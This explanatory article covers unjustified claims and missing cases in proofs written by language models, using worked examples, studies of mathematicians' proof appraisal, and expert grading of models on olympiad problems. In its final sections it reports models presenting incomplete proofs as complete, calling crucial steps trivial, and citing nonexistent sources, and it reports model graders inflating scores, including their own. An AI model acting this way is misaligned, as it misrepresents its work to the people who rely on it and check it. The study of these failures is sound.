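# Unjustified claims and missing cases in mathematical proofs written by language models

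## Unjustified claims and missing cases explained through small proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true whenever its assumptions are. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs for competitions, coursework and research, in the mix of sentences and formulas that mathematicians use. Some of these proofs reach a true conclusion but contain a gap, a place where the reader isn't given enough to get from what has been established to what is asserted. An unjustified claim is a gap in which the proof uses an assertion, true or false, without an adequate reason. A missing case is a gap in which the proof's division into cases leaves out a possibility that the problem allows, such as when an argument covers even numbers but not odd ones.

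Such gaps are easy to overlook because the conclusion is often right, so testing it on examples reveals no error. How often they occur depends heavily on which model wrote the proof and when. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform for testing mathematical AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 98% of the points on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof-writing contest for high-school students. The best model available before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. The faults are easiest to see in proofs of much simpler theorems, which a strong current model would probably prove without trouble.

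### What a proof has to supply

The strictest standard goes back about a century. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes it to the mathematician David Hilbert and defines a proof as a list of formal statements, each either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no judgement. But Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article with proofs written strictly that way.

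Every ordinary proof leaves things out, and an omission is not in itself a fault. In practice, a step counts as justified if it rests on something the reader can identify and check: an assumption of the problem, a definition, an earlier line, a calculation, or a known theorem whose conditions hold. If the reason is missing but a competent reader can supply it by routine means, the gap is fillable, though mathematicians do not always agree on which gaps are acceptable. Justification matters most for a load-bearing step, meaning one on which the conclusion depends. An unproved remark that the argument never uses again can be deleted without affecting the proof.

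How much detail a proof needs also depends on who is reading it. Chen (2019), in *The OTIS Excerpts*, a collection of notes for students training for mathematical olympiads, advises contestants to write enough to convince the grader that they know the solution. When a detail is missing, the grader has to decide whether the student could have filled it in or is bluffing, since a student who never finished the algebra can write "simplifying, we find" as easily as one who did. Chen adds that the standard is different for official solutions, because their readers already know that the author has the answer. A language model's proof is surely closer to the contestant's, since readers can't assume that the model has done the calculation it skips.

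Many proofs split a problem into cases. If A or B must hold, and the conclusion follows from each, then the conclusion holds. This takes three arguments, and writers most easily forget the one showing that A or B must hold. A division into cases is exhaustive when every possibility falls under at least one case. Cases can overlap without making the proof invalid. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incomplete division, in which someone sorts functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, and so omits every function that changes sign.

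### A proof that forgets the odd numbers

Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number (the floor of x) and ⌈x⌉ for x rounded up (the ceiling). The theorem is that

⌊n/2⌋ · ⌈n/2⌉ = ⌊n²/4⌋ for every whole number n ≥ 0.

For n = 7, the left side is 3 · 4 = 12, and the right side is 12.25 rounded down, which is also 12. Here is a proof of the identity. Let n = 2m. Then n/2 = m is a whole number, so the left side is m · m = m². The right side is n²/4 = 4m²/4 = m², again a whole number. The two sides agree, so the identity holds for every n.

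Each calculation here is correct. But the words "let n = 2m" restrict the argument to even n, and nothing later lifts the restriction. The odd numbers need a calculation of their own. Let n = 2m + 1. Then n/2 = m + ½, which rounds down to m and up to m + 1, so the left side is m(m + 1) = m² + m. On the right,

n²/4 = (4m² + 4m + 1)/4 = m² + m + ¼,

which rounds down to m² + m. Every whole number is even or odd, so the two calculations together prove the theorem.

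The proof leaves out the odd case, which is the only one where the floor and ceiling signs matter, because there is nothing to round when n is even. The theorem is still true, but this argument does not prove it, and testing the formula on particular numbers would not have revealed the gap.

The same gap can occur in a proof by induction, which proves a statement for a starting value, the base case, and then shows that if the statement holds for one number, it holds for a later one. Suppose the identity holds for some n. Replacing n by n + 2 raises both ⌊n/2⌋ and ⌈n/2⌉ by 1, so their product grows by ⌊n/2⌋ + ⌈n/2⌉ + 1, which equals n + 1. The right side also grows by n + 1, because (n + 2)²/4 = n²/4 + n + 1. If the only base case is n = 0, where both sides are 0, the proof covers only even numbers. This is easy to miss because the step itself is valid for every n, odd or even. The proof needs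 a second base case, n = 1, where both sides are again 0.

### When the omitted values make the statement false

Boundary values lie at the edge of what a problem allows, such as zero, the endpoint of an interval, or the smallest primes. They deserve separate attention because general arguments often rely on conditions that fail at exactly those values.

Take the statement that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p. It looks right, since p = 5, 7 and 11 give 24, 48 and 120. The usual proof factors p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4 because every second even number is, a point made in an explanation sent in to NRICH, a website of school mathematics problems. The product is therefore divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not p, so the product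 is also divisible by 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 24.

This argument uses only two facts about p, that it is odd and that it is not a multiple of 3. ProofWiki's *Square Modulo 24 of Odd Integer Not Divisible by 3/Proof 1* states the result for every integer with those two properties, whether or not it is prime. For example, 25 is not prime, but 25² − 1 = 624 = 24 · 26. The result fails for 2, which is even, because 2² − 1 = 3 is not divisible by 8, and it fails for 3 because 3² − 1 = 8 is not divisible by 3. Adding to the proof cannot cover these two cases, since the statement is false for them, so the theorem has to be restricted to primes p ≥ 5.

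Two problems in Chen's notes show how little a proof's appearance reveals about whether a missing case changes the answer. The first, from a 2011 US junior olympiad, asks for all positive integers n for which 2ⁿ + 12ⁿ + 2011ⁿ is a perfect square. If n is even, the sum leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which is impossible for a square. If n is odd and greater than 1, it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, which is also impossible for a square. The second argument does not cover n = 1, because 2¹ is not a multiple of 4, and in that case the sum is 2025 = 45², so n = 1 is the only solution. Chen then replaces 2011 with 2023. Both remainder arguments still work, but the sum at n = 1 is now 2037, which is not a square, so there are no solutions. A solver who forgot to check n = 1 would answer "none" to both problems and be wrong only for 2011, even though both proofs have the same gap.

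### Symmetry and "without loss of generality"

Mathematicians often write "without loss of generality" to mean that they will treat one case and that the others follow in the same way. Suppose a statement about two numbers x and y does not change when x and y are swapped. Then the writer may assume x ≤ y, since if y were smaller, one could swap the names and use the same argument. The symmetry justifies this assumption, so in a problem where x and y play different roles, the same phrase would hide a missing case. Chen is similarly wary of "worst case", which in student proofs tends to mean that the writer will consider only one case without explaining why.

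Symmetry permits a choice of order, but it does not permit the assumption that x and y are equal. On a blog, Chen, under the name vEnhance (2026), in *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, asks for the smallest value of

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + (a − 3)² + (b − 3)².

The expression to be minimized can be rearranged into (ab − 2)² + (a + b − 3)² + 6. Swapping a and b doesn't change it, so students write that by symmetry the minimum must occur at a = b, and they get about 6.02. The true minimum is 6, at (1, 2) and (2, 1), where both squares are zero. The squares are never both zero when a = b. Symmetry guarantees only that if (a, b) is a minimum point, so is (b, a). Students made this mistake long before language models did, but vEnhance remarks that the models make it infuriatingly often.

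### A true claim with no reason behind it

Let f be a function from the real numbers to the real numbers. Suppose that f is additive, meaning f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, and that f(x)² = x² for all x. The problem is to find all such functions. The second condition implies that for each x, f(x) is either x or −x. A proof might then conclude, without justification, that either f(x) = x for all x or f(x) = −x for all x.

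That line is true, but it does not follow from the one before, because the sign could still vary with x. For instance, |x| equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, and its square is x² everywhere. Infinitely many other mixtures are possible. Chen calls this the "pointwise trap" and repeats Ankan Bhattacharya's comparison that a person who is either happy or unhappy at any given moment need not be always happy or always unhappy. A reader can also spot the error quickly by noticing that the proof has not yet used additivity. If the inference were valid, it would therefore apply to |x| too, and for |x| the conclusion is false.

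Additivity closes the gap. Suppose the signs do differ, so that f(a) = a and f(b) = −b for some nonzero a and b. Then f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) = a − b. But the square of f(a + b) is (a + b)², and therefore

(a − b)² = (a + b)².

Expanding both sides leaves −2ab = 2ab, so ab = 0, which contradicts the choice of a and b. So the sign is the same for all nonzero x, and at x = 0 both formulas give 0. Since the problem is to find all such functions, a complete solution also needs a check that f(x) = x and f(x) = −x satisfy the two conditions, which they plainly do.

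Another proof avoids the trap. By additivity, f(x + 1)² = (x + 1)² becomes (f(x) + f(1))² = (x + 1)², and expanding and cancelling the square terms gives f(x) · f(1) = x. Since f(1) is 1 or −1, f(x) = f(1) · x for every x, so the sign is the same for every x.

### Gaps and other kinds of mistake

A missing case can also be described as an unjustified claim. Someone who writes "let n = 2m" and then concludes something about every n has in effect asserted that every n is even. More generally, a proof that omits a case asserts without support that the cases it lists are exhaustive. An unjustified claim can also be described as a missing case. The unsupported "hence" about f, for example, leaves out the functions with mixed signs. Two careful readers may therefore classify the same defect differently, which makes it harder to count errors by type.

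Other mistakes differ from these gaps mainly in how they would be repaired. A lemma is an auxiliary statement used to prove the main result. The false lemma "a symmetric function has its minimum at a = b" is also an unjustified claim, but the writer can't repair it by giving a reason, because none exists. In an arithmetic slip, the writer gives the reasoning but makes an error in the calculation. If the odd case above had 4m² + 4m + 2 instead of 4m² + 4m + 1, the line would be wrong, but the result would still round down to m² + m, and changing one digit would correct the proof.

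A wrong strategy is worse than a missing case or an unjustified claim. Chen considers the inequality a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a for positive a, b and c. A student might begin with the correct fact that a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ 3abc and hope to finish by showing 3abc ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a. That second inequality is false, since at a = 2, b = c = 1 the left side is 6 and the right side is 7. The theorem and the student's first step are both true, but no added detail will connect them, so the student needs a different approach. One that works is to add a³ + a³ + b³ ≥ 3a²b and the two inequalities like it, then divide by 3. An error that invalidates the whole argument in this way is called fatal, while one that a local correction or an added reason can repair is called recoverable. The forgotten odd numbers and the unexplained sign are recoverable errors, although each proof is invalid as it stands.

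### Three ways of grading a solution

In final-answer grading, a program extracts the number or formula at the end of a solution and compares it with the known answer. This takes little effort and gives consistent results, but it cannot detect a gap in the argument because the program checks only the answer. In Chen's problem with 2023, a solver who checked n = 1 and one who forgot it both answer "none" and get full marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that a problem that asks for a proof may not have a final answer to compare. The method also has little left to measure among the best models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both the AIME and the HMMT, two American contests that MathArena grades by final answer.

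Rubric grading requires somebody to read the argument. A rubric is a problem-specific marking scheme that assigns points to each partial result, and olympiad problems are usually marked from 0 to 7. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes a general version of the scale. A complete and sound proof gets 7, and a valid proof with minor slips gets 5 or 6. A proof with some correct ideas whose missing steps make it invalid overall gets 3 or 4, which is presumably where the even-only proof belongs. The points lost also depend on where the gap is. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct USAMO 2025 solutions, a gap in a fundamental step typically made the solution lose points on several later criteria as well. Graders still have to use judgement. On the 48 altered solutions, two expert annotators gave exactly the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other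 85% of the time. The sample is small and the errors were planted deliberately, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary model proofs.

An automatic grader is a language model that judges whether a proof is correct. It receives the problem and the candidate solution, sometimes along with a reference solution and a rubric. A rubric that reserves points for odd n makes it easier for the grader to notice when that case is missing. Without one, the grader has to work out unaided that the proof needed to treat odd n. Developers can also write the standard of justification into the grader's instructions. Those in *QED-Nano* (2026) allow credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little support. A grader can still pass an invalid proof, such as the one that stops at even n, which is called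 a false acceptance, or fail a valid one, which is called a false rejection. Guo and colleagues found false rejections when they compared human verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The model would mark a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even where the proof used the theorem correctly.

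## How far mathematicians agree on which gaps matter

Anyone who labels a model's proof as sound or defective relies, directly or through a rubric, on some mathematician's idea of an acceptable gap. Philosophers and education researchers began studying those ideas long before language models could write proofs. In their experiments, mathematicians agree almost completely about some bad arguments and disagree widely about others, and how far they agree depends largely on whether the gap can be filled.

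### Gaps that authors leave on purpose

Published proofs deliberately skip even steps that the argument depends on. The Sylvester-Gallai theorem states that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line contains exactly two of them. A well-known textbook proof picks a line ℓ through at least two of the points, and a given point P not on ℓ, so that the distance from P to ℓ is as small as possible. Let Q be the point of ℓ nearest to P. If ℓ contained three of the given points, two of them, A and B, would lie on the same side of Q, with A nearer to Q or at Q itself. The textbook then states without proof that A is closer to the line PB than P is to ℓ, which contradicts the choice of P and ℓ.

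The textbook supports that last assertion only with a figure, but a reader can fill the gap in a line. If θ is the angle at B between ℓ and PB, the two distances are AB · sin θ and PB · sin θ. AB is at most QB, which is shorter than PB because PB is the hypotenuse of the right triangle PQB.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed this proof to 112 mathematicians, from doctoral students to senior faculty, and asked how accurately each of twenty adjectives described it. Four of the adjectives (careful, meticulous, precise and rigorous) made up a precision score. The scores varied widely, even though the textbook calls this proof "simply the best". When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, one group of 51 rated the proof high on precision, while the other 61 people fell into two groups that rated it low. The study didn't ask participants whether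 the proof was valid, so these results don't show disagreement about correctness.

The philosopher Fallis (2003) argues in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* that the usual defence of such omissions, that a knowledgeable reader could easily fill them in, does not cover every case. Fallis separates enthymematic gaps, where the author has the intermediate steps in mind but doesn't write them down, from untraversed gaps, where the author has not checked in detail that the steps go through. Authors can leave either kind on purpose. A third kind, the inferential gap, is a mistake, because the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. Some gaps are never filled by the author or any reader. All of these can look the same on the page, which is why Chen's olympiad graders have difficulty with "simplifying, we find".

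The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme example. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos cite the group theorist Michael Aschbacher, who considers the theorem proved even though he thinks a full proof would run to over 10,000 pages and would certainly contain undetected errors.

Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and concludes in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that their practices limit the number of certain intentional gaps that reach print. On this account, whether a gap is acceptable depends partly on what referees are willing to let pass. Weber and colleagues report a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, in which 43% agreed that, when unsure of a statement in a proof, they would often check it on one or more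 carefully chosen examples and then read on, while 28% disagreed. In the same survey, 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the same gap could get past one referee and not another.

### An unexplained step that divided mathematicians

The best-studied gap in this literature is one line long and comes from Selden and Selden's 2003 paper, *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. They gave eight undergraduates, all mathematics or mathematics education majors, four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. One argument, which they labelled "the gap", goes from n² = 3x to n · n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n.

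The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't explain why. The same lines with 4 in place of 3 would "prove" that if 4 divides n² then 4 divides n, which is false for n = 2. The step requires the fact that 3 is prime and the theorem that a prime dividing a product divides one of the factors. Another argument, which the Seldens labelled "the real thing", doesn't use that theorem. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some integer k, and algebra shows that n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 in both cases.

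Selden and Selden found that the undergraduates tended to focus on surface features and that their first verdicts were no better than chance, though they improved when the interviewers' questions made them think again. Students can also reach the correct verdict without a sound reason. In a study by Alcock and Weber, thirteen mathematics majors read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them did so for a sound mathematical reason.

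In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the same four arguments to eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the United States. They were told that the arguments came from students in an introductory course on proof, and they thought aloud as they read. All eight rejected the two arguments with plain logical errors, one of which assumes at the start that n is a multiple of 3. Seven accepted the argument called "the real thing". Five judged the one called "the gap" invalid, two judged it valid, and one said that it depended.

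All eight mathematicians noticed the theorem that would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the class had already proved it. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if students could use the theorem, so they presumably couldn't, and judged the step an unjustified leap. Another would have accepted the proof from the interviewer, but would have judged the same proof from a student by what that student had been taught.

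Weber then presented harder arguments as ones a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. One was a deliberately invalid proof of a true theorem, that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. It relies on the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A counterexample is 21 = 3 · 7, since both factors leave remainder 3. All eight participants rejected this proof, whereas they had disagreed about one that relied on a true but unexplained claim. This pattern is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and a handful of arguments.

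Inglis and Alcock later gave the Seldens' two arguments to twelve more mathematicians. Pooling the results, Weber and colleagues count 12 of 20 who judged "the gap" invalid, and only 14 of 20 who judged "the real thing" valid. The second figure is more surprising. In Weber's own sample, the only person who objected to "the real thing" disliked the awkward presentation of its first three lines. Those lines also miss a small case. They introduce 3k as a positive multiple of 3, so k is at least 1, and the numbers 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 start at 4 and 5. Read literally, the proof never deals with n = 1 or n = 2. Both values are easy to check, and most readers would surely say that the student meant to include k = 0, but a strict enough grader could call the model answer incomplete.

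### A calculus proof before 109 judges

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment on a more advanced kind of gap. The researchers asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c, and told them it had been submitted to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal.

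The proof depends on exchanging a limit with an integral. To see how such an argument can work, take x > 0 and start from the formula

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1),

which holds for every k except −1. As k approaches −1, the right side approaches ln x. If the limit of the integrals on the left equals the integral of the limit, the left side approaches the integral of 1/t, and the result follows.

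Exchanging a limit and an integral can change the result. Let fₘ(t) equal m for t between 0 and 1/m, and 0 elsewhere. Each fₘ has integral 1, but at any fixed t the values are eventually 0, so the limit function has integral 0. The exchange is valid for the powers of t because tᵏ approaches 1/t uniformly between 1 and x. The argument that the mathematicians read made the exchange without justifying it.

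Weber and colleagues report that 29 of the 109 participants (27%) judged the argument valid and 80 (73%) judged it invalid. Among applied mathematicians, 50% accepted it, compared with 17% of pure mathematicians. Inglis and colleagues found that those who rejected it were also more confident in their verdicts.

### Why the verdicts differ

Mathematicians might disagree about whether a gap matters because some of them overlook it. Those who notice it might also apply different standards of rigour or have different readers in mind.

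Mathematicians could certainly overlook a gap, given how they read. Weber counted 225 occasions when a participant had to judge an assertion. On 122 of them the participant accepted it immediately, without comment. On another 77 the participant hesitated and then accepted it. Only 15 of those 77 acceptances were supported by a worked-out subproof, while 33 were supported by informal arguments and 19 by examples, and the rest were too idiosyncratic to classify. In two instances a single example was enough. One participant accepted a general claim about powers of 3 after noting that 3² + 1 is 10. The claim was true, but many false claims would have passed the same check.

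For the calculus proof, the researchers tested this explanation. After participants gave their verdicts, the researchers told them that a mathematician had criticized the exchange of limit and integral, and asked whether the criticism was reasonable and whether it was enough to make the argument invalid. Over 80% of those who had accepted the argument found the criticism reasonable, as did over 80% of those who had rejected it. Yet 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the criticism was not enough to invalidate it. If they had merely missed the gap, most should have changed their minds. Some may have been reluctant to reverse an answer they had just given, but that can't explain why 24% of those who had rejected the argument, about 19 people, also thought this gap alone was not enough. In total, around 43 of the 109 participants would tolerate the gap once it was pointed out, compared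 with the 29 who had accepted the argument at first, so drawing attention to the gap did not bring the group closer to agreement.

The difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that they have different standards of rigour, because they all read the same text, supposedly intended for the same journal. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups may have pictured the journal's readers differently.

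The evidence for imagined readers comes mainly from interviews. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said that they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Some would allow the student to assume less, and some would also work harder to make sense of an odd step if a mathematician had written it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* tests this by changing the supposed author. Interviewers attributed arguments first to a colleague and then to an undergraduate, and the nine mathematicians' evaluations of identical text shifted with the attribution. Nine interviews can show that the effect occurs, but can hardly show how large it is. They also don't separate what the reader already knows from how far the reader trusts the author to have a reason, because the two change together.

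Two studies found more agreement among mathematicians than the calculus experiment did. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found broad agreement on how people should answer when asked what mathematicians mean by "proof". Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs, and found a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods of inference. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as atypical. These results are compatible with the calculus experiment, because mathematicians can share a definition and agree on most ordinary proofs while differing over whether a particular step needs a reason.

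### What a benchmark has to state

The Seldens' "gap" shows why a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models, must specify the intended reader of its proofs. A research mathematician would say the argument uses a familiar theorem without naming it. But if students in a course have yet to prove that theorem, their grader would say the argument assumes nearly everything the exercise was meant to test. The two would label the proof differently even though both are right about the mathematics.

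A benchmark needs to specify its intended reader and the results that a proof may use without proving them. It also needs a rule for whether graders should ignore a gap that can be filled, deduct points for it, or fail the proof. Developers write such rules for some automatic graders. Without one, a grader that seems too strict may only be applying a different reader's standard.

Adding judges does not remove the problem. Two of the 109 mathematicians drawn at random would give the calculus proof the same verdict about 61% of the time. About one in six panels of three would accept it by majority vote. Larger panels would reject it more consistently, but only because most of this sample rejected it. The applied mathematicians split evenly, so a panel of them, however large, would be about as likely to accept the proof as to reject it.

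A single label also doesn't show whether a step is false or only unexplained, the distinction on which Weber's participants were most consistent. It would help if annotators recorded which step they objected to, whether what it asserts is true, and whether they could supply the missing reason themselves. Anyone using the data could then separate a false lemma, like the one about primes that all eight mathematicians rejected, from a true but unexplained step, and could apply a different rule for fillable gaps without regrading every proof.

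## Experts grade model solutions to competition problems

Mathematical olympiads already have many of the conventions that a proof benchmark has to specify. Contestants write for a grader who knows the solution, they may cite standard theorems, and graders deduct points for gaps from a maximum of seven. The problems are also new each year, so a model tested right after a contest can't have seen them in training. In 2025 several research groups took advantage of this and had former contestants grade proofs written by language models.

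### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues began testing models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The prompt included instructions to show all steps and a warning that skipping important ones would lower the grade. Four graders marked three problems each, with two graders independently marking each solution. All four had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection for one.

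The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own rubrics from solutions they had checked. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, given k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd n. Counting positions from 0 at the right, one can show that the digit in position i is at least n/2ⁱ rounded down. This bound gets weaker as i grows, so a single threshold for n works only if the number of digits is limited. There are at most k digits, because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ. The rubric deducts one of the seven points from a solution that omits this one-line remark.

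The table gives each model's average total out of 42, scored first by the experts and then by three language models that Petrov and colleagues tested as graders.

| Model | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
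| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The best model earned 30% of the points. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models got full marks, Grok 3's solution to Problem 1. A statistical test separated the top four models from most of the others but could not rank the models within either group, because six problems are too few to support a much finer ranking.

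Two features of the design slightly weaken the comparison. Petrov and colleagues added five of the models, including the top four, after the first round of grading, and the graders could partly tell which model's work they were reading. Three of the top four were also released after the problems were public, so their makers could in principle have trained them on the problems. Petrov and colleagues count the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as available beforehand. *Beyond Benchmarks* evidently doesn't, since its figure of just under 5% for the best earlier model matches the 2.0 points of Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1.

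Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

### What the words "continuing this logic" left out

For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained and put it in one of four classes. "Logic" covers fallacies and unjustified leaps, "assumption" covers unproven or incorrect assumptions, "creativity" covers fundamentally wrong strategies, and the last class covers errors in algebra or arithmetic. Logic errors were the most common. Missing cases have no class of their own and, like unjustified claims, could fall under either "logic" or "assumption". Petrov and colleagues highlight that models often called a crucial step trivial, especially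 o3-mini.

Their example of a logical error comes from Claude 3.7's work on Problem 2. Let P be a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. Suppose that for some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

Claude 3.7 assumed that all the roots were real and looked for k of them, s₁ to sₖ, such that the product (x − s₁)···(x − sₖ) has no zero coefficient, which would contradict the hypothesis. It fixed all of these roots except the last. Apart from signs, each coefficient then has the form

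σⱼ = Tⱼ + sₖ · Tⱼ₋₁,

where the T's depend only on the fixed roots. If two different values of sₖ, say r and r′, make the same σⱼ zero, then subtracting gives (r − r′) · Tⱼ₋₁ = 0, so Tⱼ₋₁ = 0. Up to this point the argument is correct. The model then wrote that "continuing this logic" all the T's would be zero, which is impossible because T₀ = 1, and concluded that some choice of sₖ makes every coefficient nonzero.

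Petrov and colleagues object that the model proved something for one index j and asserted it for all of them. A small example shows that the gap is serious. Let the fixed roots be 1 and 2, and let the remaining roots be −3 and −2/3. The two possible products are

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) = x³ − 7x + 6,

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 2/3) = x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3.

The first has no x² term and the second has no x term, so both choices fail. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a product with no zero coefficient. But a proof needs such a set of roots, and fixing all but one of them in advance may rule it out.

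The subtraction can still be used in a proof. Leaving out one root at a time from any k + 1 of them gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. Suppose each divisor has a zero coefficient. The zero must be one of the k − 1 middle coefficients, because the leading coefficient is 1 and the constant term is, up to sign, a product of nonzero roots. Two of the divisors must therefore have a zero in the same place. By the model's own subtraction, the product of the k − 1 factors they share has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero. Differentiating that product enough times makes 0 a repeated root. But Rolle's theorem implies that when a polynomial has distinct real roots, its derivatives do too, which is a contradiction. The model wrote the three words in place of most of this argument. Claude 3.7 averaged half a point out of seven on this problem, and no other model did better.

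On the same problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generalized from a special case. It took P to have the roots 1, 2, 3, ..., n, correctly noted that the divisor with roots 1 to k has no zero coefficient, and drew its conclusion for every P. When all the roots are positive, the coefficients alternate in sign and none can be zero, so the difficulty never arises. The solution left out polynomials with both positive and negative roots. Petrov and colleagues often saw this kind of generalization, and they remark that extending a pattern from small cases may work when a problem asks only for a number.

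An unstated assumption can be harder to see. Problem 4 is to prove that a point C is the midpoint of XY, where X and Y are the points where a certain circle meets a line. One of o3-mini's solutions relied on C being outside the circle, without stating this. The midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle, so this assumption contradicts the claim to be proved.

Some solutions justified their claims with invented sources. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, which is about sharing cupcakes fairly, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find. One attempt relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma" that amounts to a more general version of the problem, so even if the citation had been real, there would have been almost nothing left to prove.

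Because the graders recorded only the first fault in each solution, the classes can't show how common each kind of error is overall. A solution that begins with a false assumption and later omits a case counts once, under "assumption". Mistakes that tend to come late in a proof, such as an unchecked endpoint, will look rarer than they are. Researchers have since produced larger classifications of failed proofs.

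The three automatic graders had the rubric, a verified solution and a sample grading, but still gave points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the experts' but favoured models made by OpenAI, its developer. Researchers have since tested much stronger graders.

### Correct answers with incorrect solutions

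Few problems in the USAMO study ask for an answer, so it provides little evidence about solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) examined such solutions directly, using 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, from which each year's olympiad problems are chosen. Seven evaluators, who were former national olympiad medallists or had done or were doing a relevant PhD, labelled solutions by five models as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The team's leader reviewed the labels for consistency. The problems had been public for years, so the models may well have seen them in training, which makes their low scores more striking.

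In the table, the column of fully correct solutions covers all the problems the evaluators labelled for each model. The other two columns cover only the labelled problems that have a definite final answer.

| Model | Fully correct solutions | Correct final answers | Correct solutions among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.0% | 43.8% | 0% |
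| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 found the right final answer nearly two-thirds of the time, but the evaluators accepted none of those solutions as correct. It would have ranked first by a wide margin if only final answers had been graded.

The percentages are probably based on few solutions, though. DeepSeek-R1's 3.8% can't be a share of 455 problems, because 17 solutions would round to 3.7% and 18 to 4.0%, so the evaluators seem to have labelled only some of the problems for each model. The figures 12.5% and 14.3% equal one in eight and one in seven, so they could come from as few as eight and seven solutions. If the counts were that small, one more correct solution would have changed the last column noticeably. The large gap between correct answers and correct solutions would remain, since it appears in all five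 models.

Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the faults into six fallacies, and one solution could have several:

- Proof by example draws a general conclusion from a few instances.
- Proposal without verification puts forward a method or strategy with no argument that it works.
- Inventing wrong facts means relying on false statements or nonexistent theorems.
- Begging the question assumes what the solution has to prove.
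- Solution by trial and error finds answers by testing and gives no reason why there are no others.
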